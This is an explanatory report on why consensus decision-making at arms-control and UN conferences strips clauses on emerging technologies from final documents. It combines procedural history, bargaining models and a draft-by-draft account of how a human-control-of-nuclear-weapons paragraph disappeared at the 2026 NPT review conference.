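# Why consensus diplomacy strips emerging-technology language from multilateral final documents

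## How a consensus final document is written

Large diplomatic conferences usually end by adopting a text. For example, the states that have joined an arms-control treaty (its states parties) meet about every five years for a review conference, where they assess how the treaty has worked and set next steps. On the last day they try to adopt a final document, which some forums call an outcome document or final report. In many of these forums, states adopt the document by consensus, meaning without a vote and only if no participating state formally objects. A single government can therefore block a text that nearly all the others accept. To get a text through, chairs and delegations weaken or delete some provisions, including ones on new technologies.

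Four recent negotiations produced enough drafts and meeting reports to trace how the wording changed. At the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), delegations negotiated over human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose binding rules are in separate protocols, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2017. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have been negotiating a standing body to review advances in science and technology. Governments in the UN General Assembly negotiated commitments on artificial intelligence during WSIS+20, the twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society.

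### What counts as consensus

The UN has no single authoritative definition of consensus. UN lawyers generally understand it as the adoption of a decision without formal objection and without a vote, according to opinions collected in a 2007 Secretariat note on the working methods of UNCITRAL, the UN's trade-law commission. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention similarly defines it as "the absence of any formal objection". InforMEA, a UN information portal on environmental treaties, defines a formal objection as an oral or written statement by which a delegation tells the meeting that it objects to adoption, so a speech that only complains about a paragraph does not count.

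Unanimity is stricter than consensus. UN lawyers use "unanimity" to mean complete agreement on substance, and some UN bodies reserve the word for a vote in which nobody votes against. Consensus requires neither. Diplomatic consensus also differs from scientific consensus, a broad agreement that can survive a few dissenters. CBW Events' *Scientific and technological (S&T) developments* (2025), one of Richard Guthrie's daily reports from BWC meetings, draws this contrast. It cites the chair of the BWC working group, who has told delegates more than once that a diplomatic consensus is a text everyone can live with, not one that makes everyone happy.

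A government that dislikes a text but does not want to block it can record its objection in several ways. It can enter a reservation, or it can disassociate itself from a paragraph, which means declaring that it does not accept that part while letting the whole text pass. France did something similar in the trade-law commission in 1987, when its delegate did not oppose forwarding a draft convention on bills of exchange but had the report record that France considered the draft flawed. A delegation can also announce that it is taking no part in the decision, and lawyers then treat it as absent. These devices make consensus workable among nearly 200 governments, though they can leave some doubt about what everyone accepted. After African members of the commission entered reservations to one paragraph of a 1973 decision, African governments told another UN body that there had been no consensus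 on that paragraph.

In March 2013 Syria, Iran and North Korea objected to the draft Arms Trade Treaty at a conference whose rules required consensus. *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?*, an essay on the international-law site DIPublico, recounts the argument that followed. Mexico, supported by Japan, Nigeria and several Latin American states, said that the UN had no established definition of consensus and that the overwhelming majority could go ahead. Russia called this a manipulation of consensus. The conference president ruled that one state could block the treaty, so its supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote a few days later.

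Other presiding officers have overruled objections. At the 2010 Cancún climate conference, Mexico's foreign minister declared consensus, to applause, despite Bolivia's express objection. The essay makes a good case against this practice. If some objections don't count, someone has to decide how many are enough to block a decision. The conference is then in effect voting, and a Russian objection may well count for more than a Bolivian one. The four negotiations covered here took place in a diplomatic culture that takes the stricter view, in which a single express objection prevents consensus.

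Much depends on the chair, who judges the sense of the room, asks whether there is consensus and announces the result. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), an automatic transcript of the CCW's preparatory committee in September 2026, contains a typical exchange. The chair asked the committee to confirm its rules of procedure. Russia replied that it could agree only on the understanding that non-governmental observers would make no accusations against states, and that otherwise the decision would be void. The chair took note of the remarks, asked again, and concluded, "I see no objections. It is so decided."

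### What the rules allow and what states do

The written rules of several of these forums permit a vote. Rule 28 of the draft NPT rules for 2026, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), sets out the full procedure. Delegates must first exhaust all efforts to reach consensus. If a matter of substance still comes up for a vote, the president defers the vote for 48 hours and uses the time to seek general agreement. After that, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can decide the matter, provided it includes at least half of the participating states plus one. If all 191 parties were present and voting, 128 could adopt a final document over the opposition of the other 63. Procedural matters need only a simple majority.

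The BWC's parties borrowed their rules from the NPT, and the rules used at the BWC's Sixth Review Conference in 2006 have the same deferral and two-thirds threshold. The BWC Working Group, which is now negotiating new measures, works under the rules of the 2022 review conference, according to its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

States have left the procedure unused. MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026* (2026), from an Indian defence think tank, lists ten NPT review conferences between 1975 and 2022. Five adopted an outcome by consensus, and at the other five the parties accepted failure rather than put a final document to a vote. BWC parties had never voted either by the time of *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review* (2021), for which Revill, Borrie and colleagues interviewed veterans of BWC conferences. Most interviewees warned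 that a vote could backfire and divide the membership. Timing is also an obstacle, because a president can hardly claim to have exhausted all efforts at consensus before the final day, and by then the 48 hours no longer fit. Some experts, including the BWC historian Nicholas Sims, would still support a vote if nothing else could produce progress.

The CCW differs from the NPT in its rules as well as its habits. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) set no voting majority of any size. Rule 34 refers to Article 8 of the Convention, under which states adopt new protocols in the same way as the Convention itself, which they agreed by consensus in 1980. The NPT rules put a procedural motion to a vote, but the CCW draft sends it "to the Conference for decision", so a state can obstruct business well before anyone discusses substance. *CCW Meeting Made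 Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024), written for one of the civil-society groups affected, reports that the CCW's annual meeting in November 2024 had to proceed informally after Russia agreed to confirm the rules only with restrictions on observers. Consensus is also required by the mandate that sets what the expert group on autonomous weapons may work on and produce. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* describes the group's task as formulating elements of an instrument "by consensus".

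In the General Assembly, by contrast, consensus is preferred but not required. Committees decide by simple majority, and UN lawyers hold that any member can insist on a vote, even if the others object. An objection there prevents consensus, but the text can still pass by a vote. Even so, the Assembly adopts roughly 80 per cent of its more than 350 resolutions a year by consensus, according to *The Importance of Consensus at the UN*, a guide by C-Fam, an advocacy group that lobbies UN delegations.

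| Forum | Members | What the rules provide | Is a vote possible? | Do states vote? | Legal force of the final document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT review conference | 191 | Consensus first, then a 48-hour deferral, then a two-thirds majority | Yes | Not on a final document | Political commitment; can guide interpretation of the treaty |
| BWC review conference | 183 (March 2021) | Same as the NPT | Yes | Never, as of 2021 | Political commitment; can guide interpretation; also renews the treaty's support staff |
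| CCW review conference | 128 | Refers to Article 8 of the Convention; sets no majority | The rules contain no procedure for one | No; custom is consensus | Political commitment; binding rules need a protocol or amendment |
| UN General Assembly | 193 | Simple majority; two-thirds on important questions | Yes, if any member asks | Yes, on roughly a fifth of resolutions | Recommendation to states; binding on internal matters such as the UN budget |

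### From working paper to final text

A provision often begins as a working paper, a proposal that one or more states submit under their own names. Officials in capitals need as long to study a late paper as an early one, and a delegation cannot accept wording that its ministry has not cleared, so sound ideas that arrive late tend to fail. By August 2016, states had submitted 39 papers for the BWC review conference that November. Revill and colleagues advise sponsors to frame proposals so that they alienate as few governments as possible, and note that less prescriptive proposals can sometimes achieve more. Diplomats use the term "constructive ambiguity" for wording loose enough that governments with different positions can accept it. A sponsor who follows this advice may weaken a proposal before anyone has objected to it.

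The presiding diplomat then turns the papers and the debate into a chair's draft. At the four-week 2026 NPT conference, President Do Hung Viet did this unusually early. According to *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy, 2026), which followed the text from New York, "Draft Zero" came out on 6 May, in the second week, whereas delegates in 2022 had waited until the last week for a comparable draft. Draft Zero had 16 preambular paragraphs, which set out context and principles, and 91 operative ones, which contain the review and the commitments. Delegations responded with many amendments. A first revision followed on 13 May, and the president announced a second for the Sunday before the final week. Elbahtimy judges that the president wrote both early drafts to avoid known red lines, which left them low on ambition.

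Delegations go through a draft in readings, often paragraph by paragraph, and mark the wording they cannot accept, traditionally with square brackets. When the trade-law commission failed to agree on parts of a draft convention in 1972, it bracketed those provisions and left them to a later conference. Diplomats call a single document that the chair revises continuously a rolling text. The BWC working group colours passages of its rolling text and aims to turn the yellow ones green. Its chair has also told delegates that "silence during our reading will be taken as agreement with my draft", according to a United Nations transcript. A delegation therefore need not speak to support a paragraph, but must offer alternative wording if it dislikes one.

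Such marks can overstate progress. CBW Events (2026) reported that, after the working group's ninth session in 2026, the convention's secretariat calculated that 93.5 per cent of the text was green, meaning delegates had accepted it, with five working days of negotiation left. But that figure does not reflect how hard the remaining text is to agree on. To make progress on other parts, the chair had set aside two of the most divisive subjects, including the role of consensus in the activities that the text would set up.

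A green or unbracketed paragraph is not safe either. Negotiators treat the document as a package, under the maxim that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, and a government may withhold consent on one subject to gain something on another. This is partly why open readings break down. Elbahtimy explains that each government cares intensely about a few issues and much less about the rest, and that a sequential reading prevents trades across issues. When the NPT conference began going through its second revision in order, it did not finish the preamble in two full plenary sessions. The next day the president moved the talks behind closed doors, without observers or a webcast.

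Closed consultations are normal. The BWC rules make all committee meetings except plenaries private, and presidents commonly ask individual diplomats, known as friends of the chair, to settle a single subject in small groups. Outsiders can compare two drafts and find the missing sentence, but they often cannot establish who asked for its removal or what that government received in return. Accounts of why a passage disappeared therefore need to be read with caution.

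Negotiators have long left subjects out of final documents to reach consensus, and this has sometimes worked as intended. In 1980, several governments suspected that an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk came from a weapons programme, but parties to the Biological Weapons Convention held back their specific concerns until they had agreed the final declaration of their first review conference. In 1996, they omitted Iraq's admission that it had violated the convention, which allowed them to reach an agreement that kept talks on a new protocol going. Both omissions concerned a major issue, compliance with the treaty.

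States can make some decisions without meeting. Under a silence procedure, the chair circulates a proposal with a deadline, and it counts as accepted unless a state objects in time. CCW parties used a written silence procedure to choose the president of their 2026 review conference. Western states nominated the Swiss ambassador on 17 June, and the parties endorsed the nomination on 24 June. Because a state must act to block a proposal, a government with no firm instructions can let the deadline pass.

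Time pressure affects the negotiation at the end of a conference. The NPT and BWC rules normally require a substantive amendment to be circulated in all official languages 24 hours before the conference decides on it. The conference may waive this rule, and a redraft on the last night can leave delegates only hours to obtain instructions. In December 2001 the United States introduced a proposal two hours before the BWC review conference was due to end. Pearson and Sims (2002) hold that this caused the conference to adjourn for almost a year. The last day in 2022 went better. According to CBW Events (2022), delegates worked through the BWC draft paragraph by paragraph, deleted one paragraph, amended two others and adopted the document at 18:14.

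The chair decides whether to put the text to the conference. If a government has signaled that it will object, the chair can remove the offending passage, present the text anyway and make that government object in public, or give up on an agreed document. Without an agreed document, participants may settle for a procedural report that lists meetings and papers, or the chair may issue a summary in his or her own name. All three preparatory sessions before the 2026 NPT conference failed to agree on recommendations, and a chair's summary took their place.

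### Why governments fight over a text that does not bind them

The UN's lawyers are clear that adoption by consensus adds nothing to a document's legal force, and a recommendation remains a recommendation whether or not states vote on it. Governments still spend weeks on single phrases, partly because wording adopted by consensus becomes agreed language, which delegations reuse in later negotiations because others have already accepted it and can less easily refuse it. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* relates that before the GGE's March 2026 session, some participants complained that the chair's text on autonomous weapons lacked previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. Under the agenda for the 2026 NPT conference, delegates were to take into account the outcomes of the 1995, 2000 and 2010 conferences. The agenda left out the failed conferences of 2005,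 2015 and 2022 because they produced no agreed outcome.

This habit puts new technologies at a disadvantage, because drafters have little earlier wording to copy and each government has to consider where a new phrase might be used next. Drafters can also have good reasons to keep the wording general. In the BWC working group in 2025, some delegates wanted a "technology-agnostic" text because a list of particular techniques would soon be out of date. Many analysts think the convention has such a long reach because its definitions contain no such list. When a final document does not mention a technology, it therefore does not always mean that a reference was blocked.

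Final documents also keep institutions running. The BWC has no permanent organization, only a small support unit (three people in 2021) that closes if the parties don't renew its mandate. In 2022 they extended the mandate to 2027, allowed the unit one more staff member and set the next year's meeting dates, according to CBW Events (2022). The mandate of the GGE on autonomous weapons also has an end date, in 2026. Governments that want such work to continue need a decision to renew it, so a government content to see it end can wait.

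The text may also affect how states read the treaty. Under international law, interpreters must take account of later agreements among the parties about what a treaty means. BWC parties use their final documents to record such agreements as "additional understandings", which define or elaborate a provision or give guidance on carrying it out. Successive review conferences have affirmed in this way that the ban in Article I covers new scientific and technological developments, so the parties have extended the 1972 treaty to techniques unknown to its drafters without amending it.

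## Why one objection can outweigh a large majority

A government that expects a phrase to guide later readings of a treaty has a reason to refuse it, and under consensus its refusal blocks the phrase for everyone. Most of the theory about this kind of bargaining comes from outside disarmament, from economists who studied constitutions and property disputes and political scientists who studied legislatures and trade talks. Their models can be used to explain how one objector can get a clause removed that every other state wants to keep, and when that objector will give in.

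### What one consent is worth

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the basic argument in *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. Two people who would both gain from a trade still have to agree on terms, and each tries to get more by hiding how much the deal is worth to them. This effort makes sense for each person but is wasteful overall, because it only moves a fixed gain from one to the other. When a whole group must agree, any member can deny the others the entire gain, so each member's consent is worth as much to the group as the agreement itself. In a larger group, each member also bears less responsibility for a failure and is slower to make concessions.

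A rule short of unanimity weakens a holdout by giving the others an alternative. In some municipalities, an owner can depart from the zoning plan unless 20 per cent of the neighbouring owners protest. If every neighbour had to consent, the most stubborn could demand the full value of the project. Under the 20 per cent rule, that neighbour needs allies to block it, and they may prefer to take compensation, so even a modest offer becomes hard to refuse. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that the effort of reaching a decision drops steeply once the rule no longer requires unanimity. The NPT's unused two-thirds procedure would probably have a similar effect, since the president would not need any particular government's vote.

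Buchanan and Tullock were fairly confident that rational bargainers would eventually reach an efficient deal, because the gain is still available after each failed attempt. That reasoning fits poorly with a conference that closes on a fixed day. They also noticed that people bargain less hard when they settle a matter in small steps, since each step leaves less to win. Diplomats lose that advantage when they treat the document as a package, because the last government to consent is then bargaining over the whole text.

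*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) offers a more general way to compare decision rules. A "veto player" is any person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Change is possible only if there is an alternative that all the veto players prefer to the status quo, and the range of such alternatives shrinks as their positions move apart. In the European Union, for example, each government could in practice block legislation in the Council of Ministers until 1987. The Single European Act then introduced qualified majority voting, hundreds of laws followed, and the single market was complete within five years. This suggests that removing vetoes makes change easier, although governments that agree to give up their vetoes probably also want the legislation more than before.

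### One clause and 128 states

Under the consensus rule, a clause fails if any state objects. If each of the CCW's 128 parties independently accepts a clause with probability 0.99, the probability that all of them accept it is 0.99^128, or about 0.28. The clause therefore fails almost three times in four, even though barely more than one state objects on average. For the clause to have an even chance, each state's probability of accepting it would have to be about 0.995. Under a two-thirds rule with every party voting, stopping the same clause would take 43 objectors, so it would pass almost every time.

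The assumption of independence is false, because governments coordinate in regional groups and alliances, and many follow a larger partner on subjects they do not study themselves. If the 128 parties formed 12 blocs, and each bloc independently had the same 0.99 probability of accepting the clause, it would pass about 89 per cent of the time. If all 128 moved together, it would pass 99 per cent of the time.

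Tsebelis gives another reason why counting members can mislead. He calls a veto player "absorbed" if its position lies between those of other veto players. An absorbed player adds no new obstacle, because any change that suits the outer players also suits the one in the middle. Two governments at opposite ends of a dispute can therefore restrict the outcome as much as 50 governments spread between them. A body can admit a dozen moderate members without making agreement harder, but a single new member with an extreme position may make it impossible.

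The difficulty of objecting alone also links the states' decisions. A mildly unhappy government will often stay silent if it would be the only objector, which improves the clause's chances. But once a major power has objected, others can easily join it, so objections tend to cluster. Treating 0.99 as fixed also ignores bargaining, since a government may oppose wording it could accept in the hope of getting something for its consent. The figure of 0.28 therefore illustrates why near-universal support is not enough under consensus if even a small amount of opposition is spread across many separate decision-makers, but it does not forecast the outcome of any real conference.

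### When a threat to block succeeds

As a second example, suppose an objecting state is deciding whether to block a final document. It gains 3 from having the document, loses 5 from one clause in it, and loses 1 through criticism and lost goodwill if it blocks. Each state in the majority values the document at 4 and the clause at a further 2.

| Result | Objecting state | Each state in the majority |
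|---|---|---|
| Document with the clause | 3 − 5 = −2 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Document without the clause | 3 | 4 |
| The state blocks the document | −1 | 0 |

If the majority insists on the clause, the objector blocks the document, because a document with the clause is worth −2 to it and no document is worth −1. The threat is credible because the objector would carry it out even at the last moment. The majority must then choose between a document without the clause, worth 4, and no document, worth nothing, so it deletes the clause. This happens even though 127 states want the clause, only one doesn't, and nobody wants the document to fail.

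If the penalty for blocking rises from 1 to 3, the objector gets −3 by blocking and −2 by accepting, so it accepts, and the clause survives even though nobody's opinion of it has changed. In general, a state blocks when its loss from the clause is greater than the value it places on the document plus the penalty for blocking. In this example, the threshold is a loss of 4 when the penalty is 1 and a loss of 6 when the penalty is 3.

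The majority concedes more than it needs to when it deletes the clause. It could instead redraft the clause to reduce the objector's loss from 5 to slightly below 4, or offer a concession on another subject worth slightly more than 1 to the objector. The majority should prefer that concession to deletion if it would lose less than 2 by making it. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, the preceding chapter of their book, Buchanan and Tullock treat such compensation as the normal way to obtain consent. In their example, smoke from a factory damages nearby homes, and everyone can support a plan in which the homeowners pay a tax that covers the factory's cost of fitting a smoke filter. A delegation makes a similar trade when it yields on one paragraph in return for another.

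Delegations sometimes delete a clause outright, in part because the majority doesn't know how much the objector would lose from it. A state that would lose only 3.5 would accept the clause (−0.5 is better than −1), but it gains by pretending that the loss is 5. If the majority keeps the clause, it gets 6 when the objection is a bluff and nothing when it is real. If it deletes the clause, it gets 4 for certain. Deletion is the better bet if the majority thinks the threat has more than a one-in-three chance of being real, so a state can win a deletion with a threat that it probably wouldn't carry out.

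A clause may survive if the objector can let the text pass without accepting all of it. The title of *Unanimity or standing aside* (2023), a paper on the climate negotiations, refers to one such option, in which a dissenting party stands aside and leaves the decision to the others. Disassociating from a paragraph has a similar effect. In the example, disassociation would save the clause if it reduced the objector's loss to below 4. It will not satisfy a government that mainly fears what other states will do with the wording.

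If a second, unrelated dispute will sink the document anyway, deleting the technology clause still leaves the majority with no agreed document. It also gives up a passage that supporters could have cited from the last draft. The original objector escapes blame for blocking the document because another government takes it. Delegations rarely know at the time that a second dispute will be fatal. Chairs usually have to resolve disputes one by one, and each concession is useful only if the later ones succeed too. Supporters who expect the conference to fail anyway therefore have good reason to keep their clause. The same calculation arises when one project waits on other disputes, as with the proposed science review body for biological weapons.

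### Who can afford to object

Some governments can block consensus much more easily than others. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg, 2002) examines this difference at the World Trade Organization and its predecessor, the GATT, where members also decide by consensus. When members bargain by the rules alone, each can refuse a deal that would leave it worse off, and the results are roughly symmetrical. But powerful members can also use pressure from outside the rules, "invisibly weighting" the process, and the resulting consensus may leave some members worse off than before. Steinberg finds that members launched trade rounds through rule-based bargaining but closed them through power-based bargaining. He calls this organized hypocrisy because it combines formal equality with unequal influence.

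*Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) also argues, from a legal perspective, that consensus favours the status quo and that members differ in their ability to maintain a veto. In the example, the penalty for blocking might be 1 for a major power and 3 for a small state that depends on others for trade or aid. The major power would get the clause deleted, while the small state would accept it. This evidence comes from trade, where a large economy can threaten to withhold access to its market. Governments have fewer such threats available at disarmament conferences, though they can still apply pressure through aid and alliances.

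Domestic politics also limits what negotiators can accept. Putnam (1988) describes diplomacy as a game played at two tables, one with foreign governments and one with the domestic groups whose approval a negotiator needs. A negotiator's "win-set" is the range of agreements those groups would approve, and a deal is possible only if the negotiators' win-sets overlap. A small win-set can be an advantage, because a diplomat can truthfully say that domestic groups would reject anything more. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the US secretary of state repeatedly reminded the Panamanians that the treaty needed 67 votes in the Senate. If both sides narrow their win-sets too far, however, no agreement is left that both could approve, even though neither side wanted the talks to fail.

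Putnam adds that a country's win-set, the range of agreements it could ratify at home, is smaller when the country loses little by failing to reach a deal. Self-sufficient countries are therefore likely to sign fewer agreements and drive harder bargains over those they do sign. This probably applies to many final documents, because the treaty and all the earlier texts usually remain in place when a government blocks a new one. The government loses only the new commitments, some of which it may not have wanted.

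A delegation's position may also be more rigid than its government's overall interests would suggest. The group with the greatest interest in a subject usually holds the most extreme position on it. In the Law of the Sea negotiations, the US Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining. Putnam warns that if each agency sets the national position on its own subject, the combined package will almost certainly be unacceptable abroad. Similarly, if a defence ministry alone decided its country's position on a military technology clause, the diplomats might gladly trade the clause for progress elsewhere but would have no authority to do so.

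### What the chair can do

The chair is in the best position to tell a bluff from a real objection. *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* (Tallberg, 2006) explains why governments give up some control to a presiding officer. Each government has reasons to hide what it would accept, but if they all do so, talks can collapse even though an acceptable deal exists. Governments therefore tell the chair their limits privately, and the chair uses this information to draft a compromise. The chair also decides when and in what format to meet, who speaks, and how to summarize the result.

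Much of this influence comes through a single negotiating text. *Negotiating by Consensus* (Buzan, 1981), a study of the Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, defines this as a text with one draft article on each issue instead of several competing versions. It has no formal status and commits nobody, but it draws states away from their opening positions and is likely to influence the outcome substantially. If the chair leaves a clause out, its supporters must persuade everybody to add it, whereas opponents of a clause the chair includes must ask for its removal, possibly in front of other delegations.

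Tallberg expects chairs to use these powers partly for their own ends. Consensus limits how far they can go, because every state must be able to accept the result, which leaves fewer possible agreements than majority voting does. Even a chair with no view on a technology can affect what happens to it, because presiding officers tend to get credit for an adopted document. One who cares mainly about adoption will delete a doubtful clause sooner than its supporters would. Tallberg also sets out a rival theory, in which chairs follow a norm of neutrality and persuade others through the legitimacy of the office. A chair could remove whatever draws an objection under either theory, so a deletion alone is weak evidence of the chair's motives.

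Good management may help talks reach consensus. *The ‘power of process’* compares the 2009 UN climate summit in Copenhagen, which broke down, with the 2010 summit in Cancún, which reached agreement. It argues that power and interests stayed largely the same and that changes in how the organizers ran the talks explain much of the difference. But Cancún is hard to use as a model for forums that apply consensus more strictly, because its president declared consensus over Bolivia's objection. Chairs may also have less freedom on the issues where they need it most. *Issue Salience And Controversy* (2015), which examines four UN cases, starts from the hypothesis that states watch the chair more closely when an issue is important and opinion is polarized.

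### Five ways to weaken a clause

A chair can try to satisfy an objector without cutting a passage. Suppose a draft contains the sentence "States will test AI-enabled weapons under realistic conditions before using them." Negotiators could change it in five ways.

| Operation | Possible result | What supporters keep |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | No sentence on testing | Nothing in the adopted text |
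| Weaker verb | "States should consider testing AI-enabled weapons under realistic conditions before using them." | The subject and the detail, without a commitment |
| Generalisation | "States will take appropriate precautions with emerging technologies." | A commitment, but to nothing in particular |
| Move to the preamble | "Recognizing the value of testing AI-enabled weapons before their use," | A named concern, with no action attached |
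| Postponement | "The expert group will continue to consider testing." | A place on another body's agenda |

Deleting a clause leaves supporters with no agreed language on the subject, but it also avoids setting a weak precedent. Softening the clause's verb gives them wording to reuse and perhaps strengthen at the next conference, but opponents can cite the same wording to argue that states have already settled how far they are willing to go. Supporters who expect a better opportunity soon may therefore prefer no clause to a weak one.

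Generalisation often relies on constructive ambiguity. Buzan cites the 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf, which set the shelf's outer edge at a depth of 200 metres or wherever exploitation remained possible. The second criterion allowed the boundary to move outward as extraction technology improved. A 1970 UN declaration on the seabed similarly left the term "peaceful purposes" undefined. General wording can also be a sensible drafting choice, as in the BWC talks, so a broader term is weaker only if it requires less of states in practice.

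Postponing a clause by sending it to another body can be useful if that body has experts and time. But if that body also works by consensus, the objector can block the clause again there, and may first have a say over the mandate. Negotiators can also weaken a clause several times in successive drafts, for example by changing "will" to "should consider" and then moving the clause into the preamble. Readers can see these changes only by comparing all the drafts, because the final document alone might suggest that nobody proposed stronger language.

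### Why clauses on new technologies may be the first to go

The same bargaining can remove clauses on inspections or regional security. But there are five reasons to suspect that technology clauses are especially vulnerable. These are hypotheses that can be tested against the drafts and meeting records from the four negotiations.

The most obvious possible explanation is that negotiators have no agreed language from earlier documents to fall back on, so the easiest way to resolve a deadlock is to delete the disputed text. If this is a factor, clauses that reuse earlier wording should survive more often than new clauses that require just as much of states.

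Disputed definitions also make agreement harder. A government that doesn't know whether "autonomous" covers its existing missile defences can't tell what a clause would require it to give up, and its lawyers will probably advise it to assume a broad reading. If this is why governments object, the records should show delegations arguing over terms and scope, and a narrower definition or an explicit exception should sometimes make the clause acceptable. If objections continue after the definition is settled, the concern about the definition was probably a pretext.

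The burden of a technology clause may also fall on very few states. Suppose five governments have advanced programmes. The clause would restrict them immediately, while most of the others would give up nothing. The five are also likely to be among the self-sufficient powers that, in Putnam's account, lose least when a negotiation fails. If this explanation is right, objections should come mainly from states that own or are developing the technology. Frequent objections from states without programmes would count against it, unless those states were acting for an ally.

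Uncertainty about the future can make governments cautious even if a clause would do them little harm today. In the earlier example, the objector blocks if its loss is above 4. If it expects an 80 per cent chance of losing 2 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 10, its average loss is 3.6. A government that goes by averages would accept the clause, but one that plans for the worst case would block it. Uncertainty can also make agreement easier. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock assume that people choosing a constitution do not know which side of future decisions they will be on, and that this helps them reach general agreement. A state that cannot tell whether it will be the user or the target of a new weapon might similarly welcome limits on it. If so, the best time to agree on a clause would be before governments know who will benefit.

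Lastly, supporters may simply care more about other clauses. The one-in-three threshold assumed a majority that valued the document at 4 and the clause at 2. If the clause is worth only 0.4 to them, they should delete it once the chance of a real block exceeds about one in eleven. A clause can have very wide support and still be easy to remove, because few of its supporters would risk anything for it. When this happens, the technology clause disappears early and quietly while its sponsors keep fighting over disarmament timetables or money.

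One deletion could fit all five of these explanations. The most useful comparison is between how often negotiators cut technology clauses and how often they cut clauses on older subjects in the same draft. If the rates are similar, technology clauses have no special weakness, and the explanation lies in the decision rule or the political climate. Sponsors who expect an objection may also leave a subject out from the start, and comparing drafts will not reveal these omissions.

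### The case for letting one state block

Defenders of consensus reply that a veto usually reveals a real lack of agreement, which a vote would only hide. Buchanan and Tullock supply part of the argument, although they emphasize the time and effort that unanimity requires. They point out in *The Rule of Unanimity* that under any weaker rule, the winning side can impose losses on the rest without compensating them. A consensus rule protects every member against this. Most disarmament forums resemble the deeply divided communities described in *The Costs of Decision-Making*, which find near-unanimity very hard to reach but whose members fear each other too much to accept anything less.

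The second part of the argument concerns compliance. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) models an organization in which no outside authority can make a country follow a collective decision, and finds that unanimity is the best rule under a wide range of conditions. This might hold for a new weapon because, if a majority adopted limits and the few states that build the weapon ignored them, the vote would change little and might discredit the forum. Important governments may also refuse to negotiate under any other rule. According to Reaching Critical Will (2009), the United States, the world's biggest arms producer and exporter, demanded the consensus mandate for the Arms Trade Treaty talks.

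Both points have good replies. A veto shows that a government prefers no document to the text on offer, or wants others to think so, but it doesn't show which clause is the problem or whether a small change would solve it. A state that bluffs about a loss of 3.5 makes the same speech as one that really loses 5. The compliance argument is stronger for binding rules than for final documents, most of which only recommend action. Even for treaties, majority adoption is a normal practice with a basis in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, as Backchannel's *The Consensus Syndrome* argues about the plastics negotiations. States that vote against a treaty can decline to join it, and the others can still bind themselves.

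One compromise is to seek consensus but allow a vote if it fails. The United Nations (2014) calls the Third Conference on the Law of the Sea the first major conference to rely on consensus, but its rules allowed a vote if two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the participating states, found that efforts to agree had failed. The possibility of a vote limits what a lone holdout can demand if the holdout believes the others would use it. Few governments have reason to believe this of the members of the NPT or BWC, who have never voted on a final document. States do vote in the General Assembly, so it is a better test of whether technology clauses survive when a single objection cannot block them.

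## How human control of nuclear weapons left the 2026 NPT draft

The Eleventh NPT Review Conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. Its president, Vietnam's UN ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated five drafts of a final document, the first on 6 May and the last at midnight at the start of the closing day. The first three contained a widely supported paragraph on human control of nuclear weapons. On the evening of 20 May, the president replaced it with a general phrase about emerging technologies. The conference ended two days later without a final document.

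Governments operate their nuclear forces through command, control and communications systems, which include the sensors that warn of an attack and the links that carry a leader's orders. Some militaries may want AI to analyse the warning data faster or to recommend a response. Delegations worried about what this could do in a crisis. The Arms Control Association, a US group, reported from the conference that several delegations thought even the first draft did too little about it (*Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*, 2026).

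### Five versions of one paragraph

| Draft | Date | Human control | New technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Zero, paragraph 61 | 6 May | "effective maintenance of human control over nuclear weapons at all times" | States should work towards agreed measures to reduce the risks of "emerging technologies", with two examples |
| Rev.1, paragraph 60 | 13 May | "human control and involvement over decisions to employ nuclear weapons" | The same, with the words "in particular artificial intelligence" |
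| Rev.2, paragraph 59 | 17 May | The same, with "full and effective" maintenance | AI still named; examples gone; potential benefits added |
| Rev.3 | 20 May | Nothing | "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" |
| Final draft | 22 May | Nothing | The same phrase as in Rev.3 |

Two unsigned comparisons of the drafts, both called *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*, reproduce the first three versions of the paragraph. They are not UN documents, but their wording matches the phrases that the Arms Control Association, Elbahtimy and the UN press office quoted from the same drafts.

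Rev.1 was partly a response to requests from states. Many had supported the call for human control, but several wanted it to explicitly cover decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* reports that several also pressed for stronger language on AI. The president made both changes, though the first probably narrowed the commitment. Control "over nuclear weapons" could extend to warning systems, alert levels and the handling of warheads, whereas control over "decisions to employ" them covers only the choice to use them.

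He also added a line welcoming the nuclear-weapon states' statements on the subject. The United States, Britain and France had made one for the 2022 review conference, in very similar words, and Presidents Biden and Xi had made another in November 2024. Governments should find it easier to accept wording they have already used about themselves, so the redraft looks like an attempt to win the nuclear-weapon states' support.

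According to the second *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* comparison, the president strengthened "effective" to "full and effective" in Rev.2 and changed the purpose of future discussions from building confidence to agreeing on measures. But he cut an opening sentence that expressed concern about recent developments, along with both examples of risk: interference with command and control, and the entanglement of conventional and nuclear forces. Such entanglement might lead a government to mistake a conventional attack on shared radars for the start of a nuclear one. He also added that states should maximize the benefits of emerging technologies for disarmament and non-proliferation.

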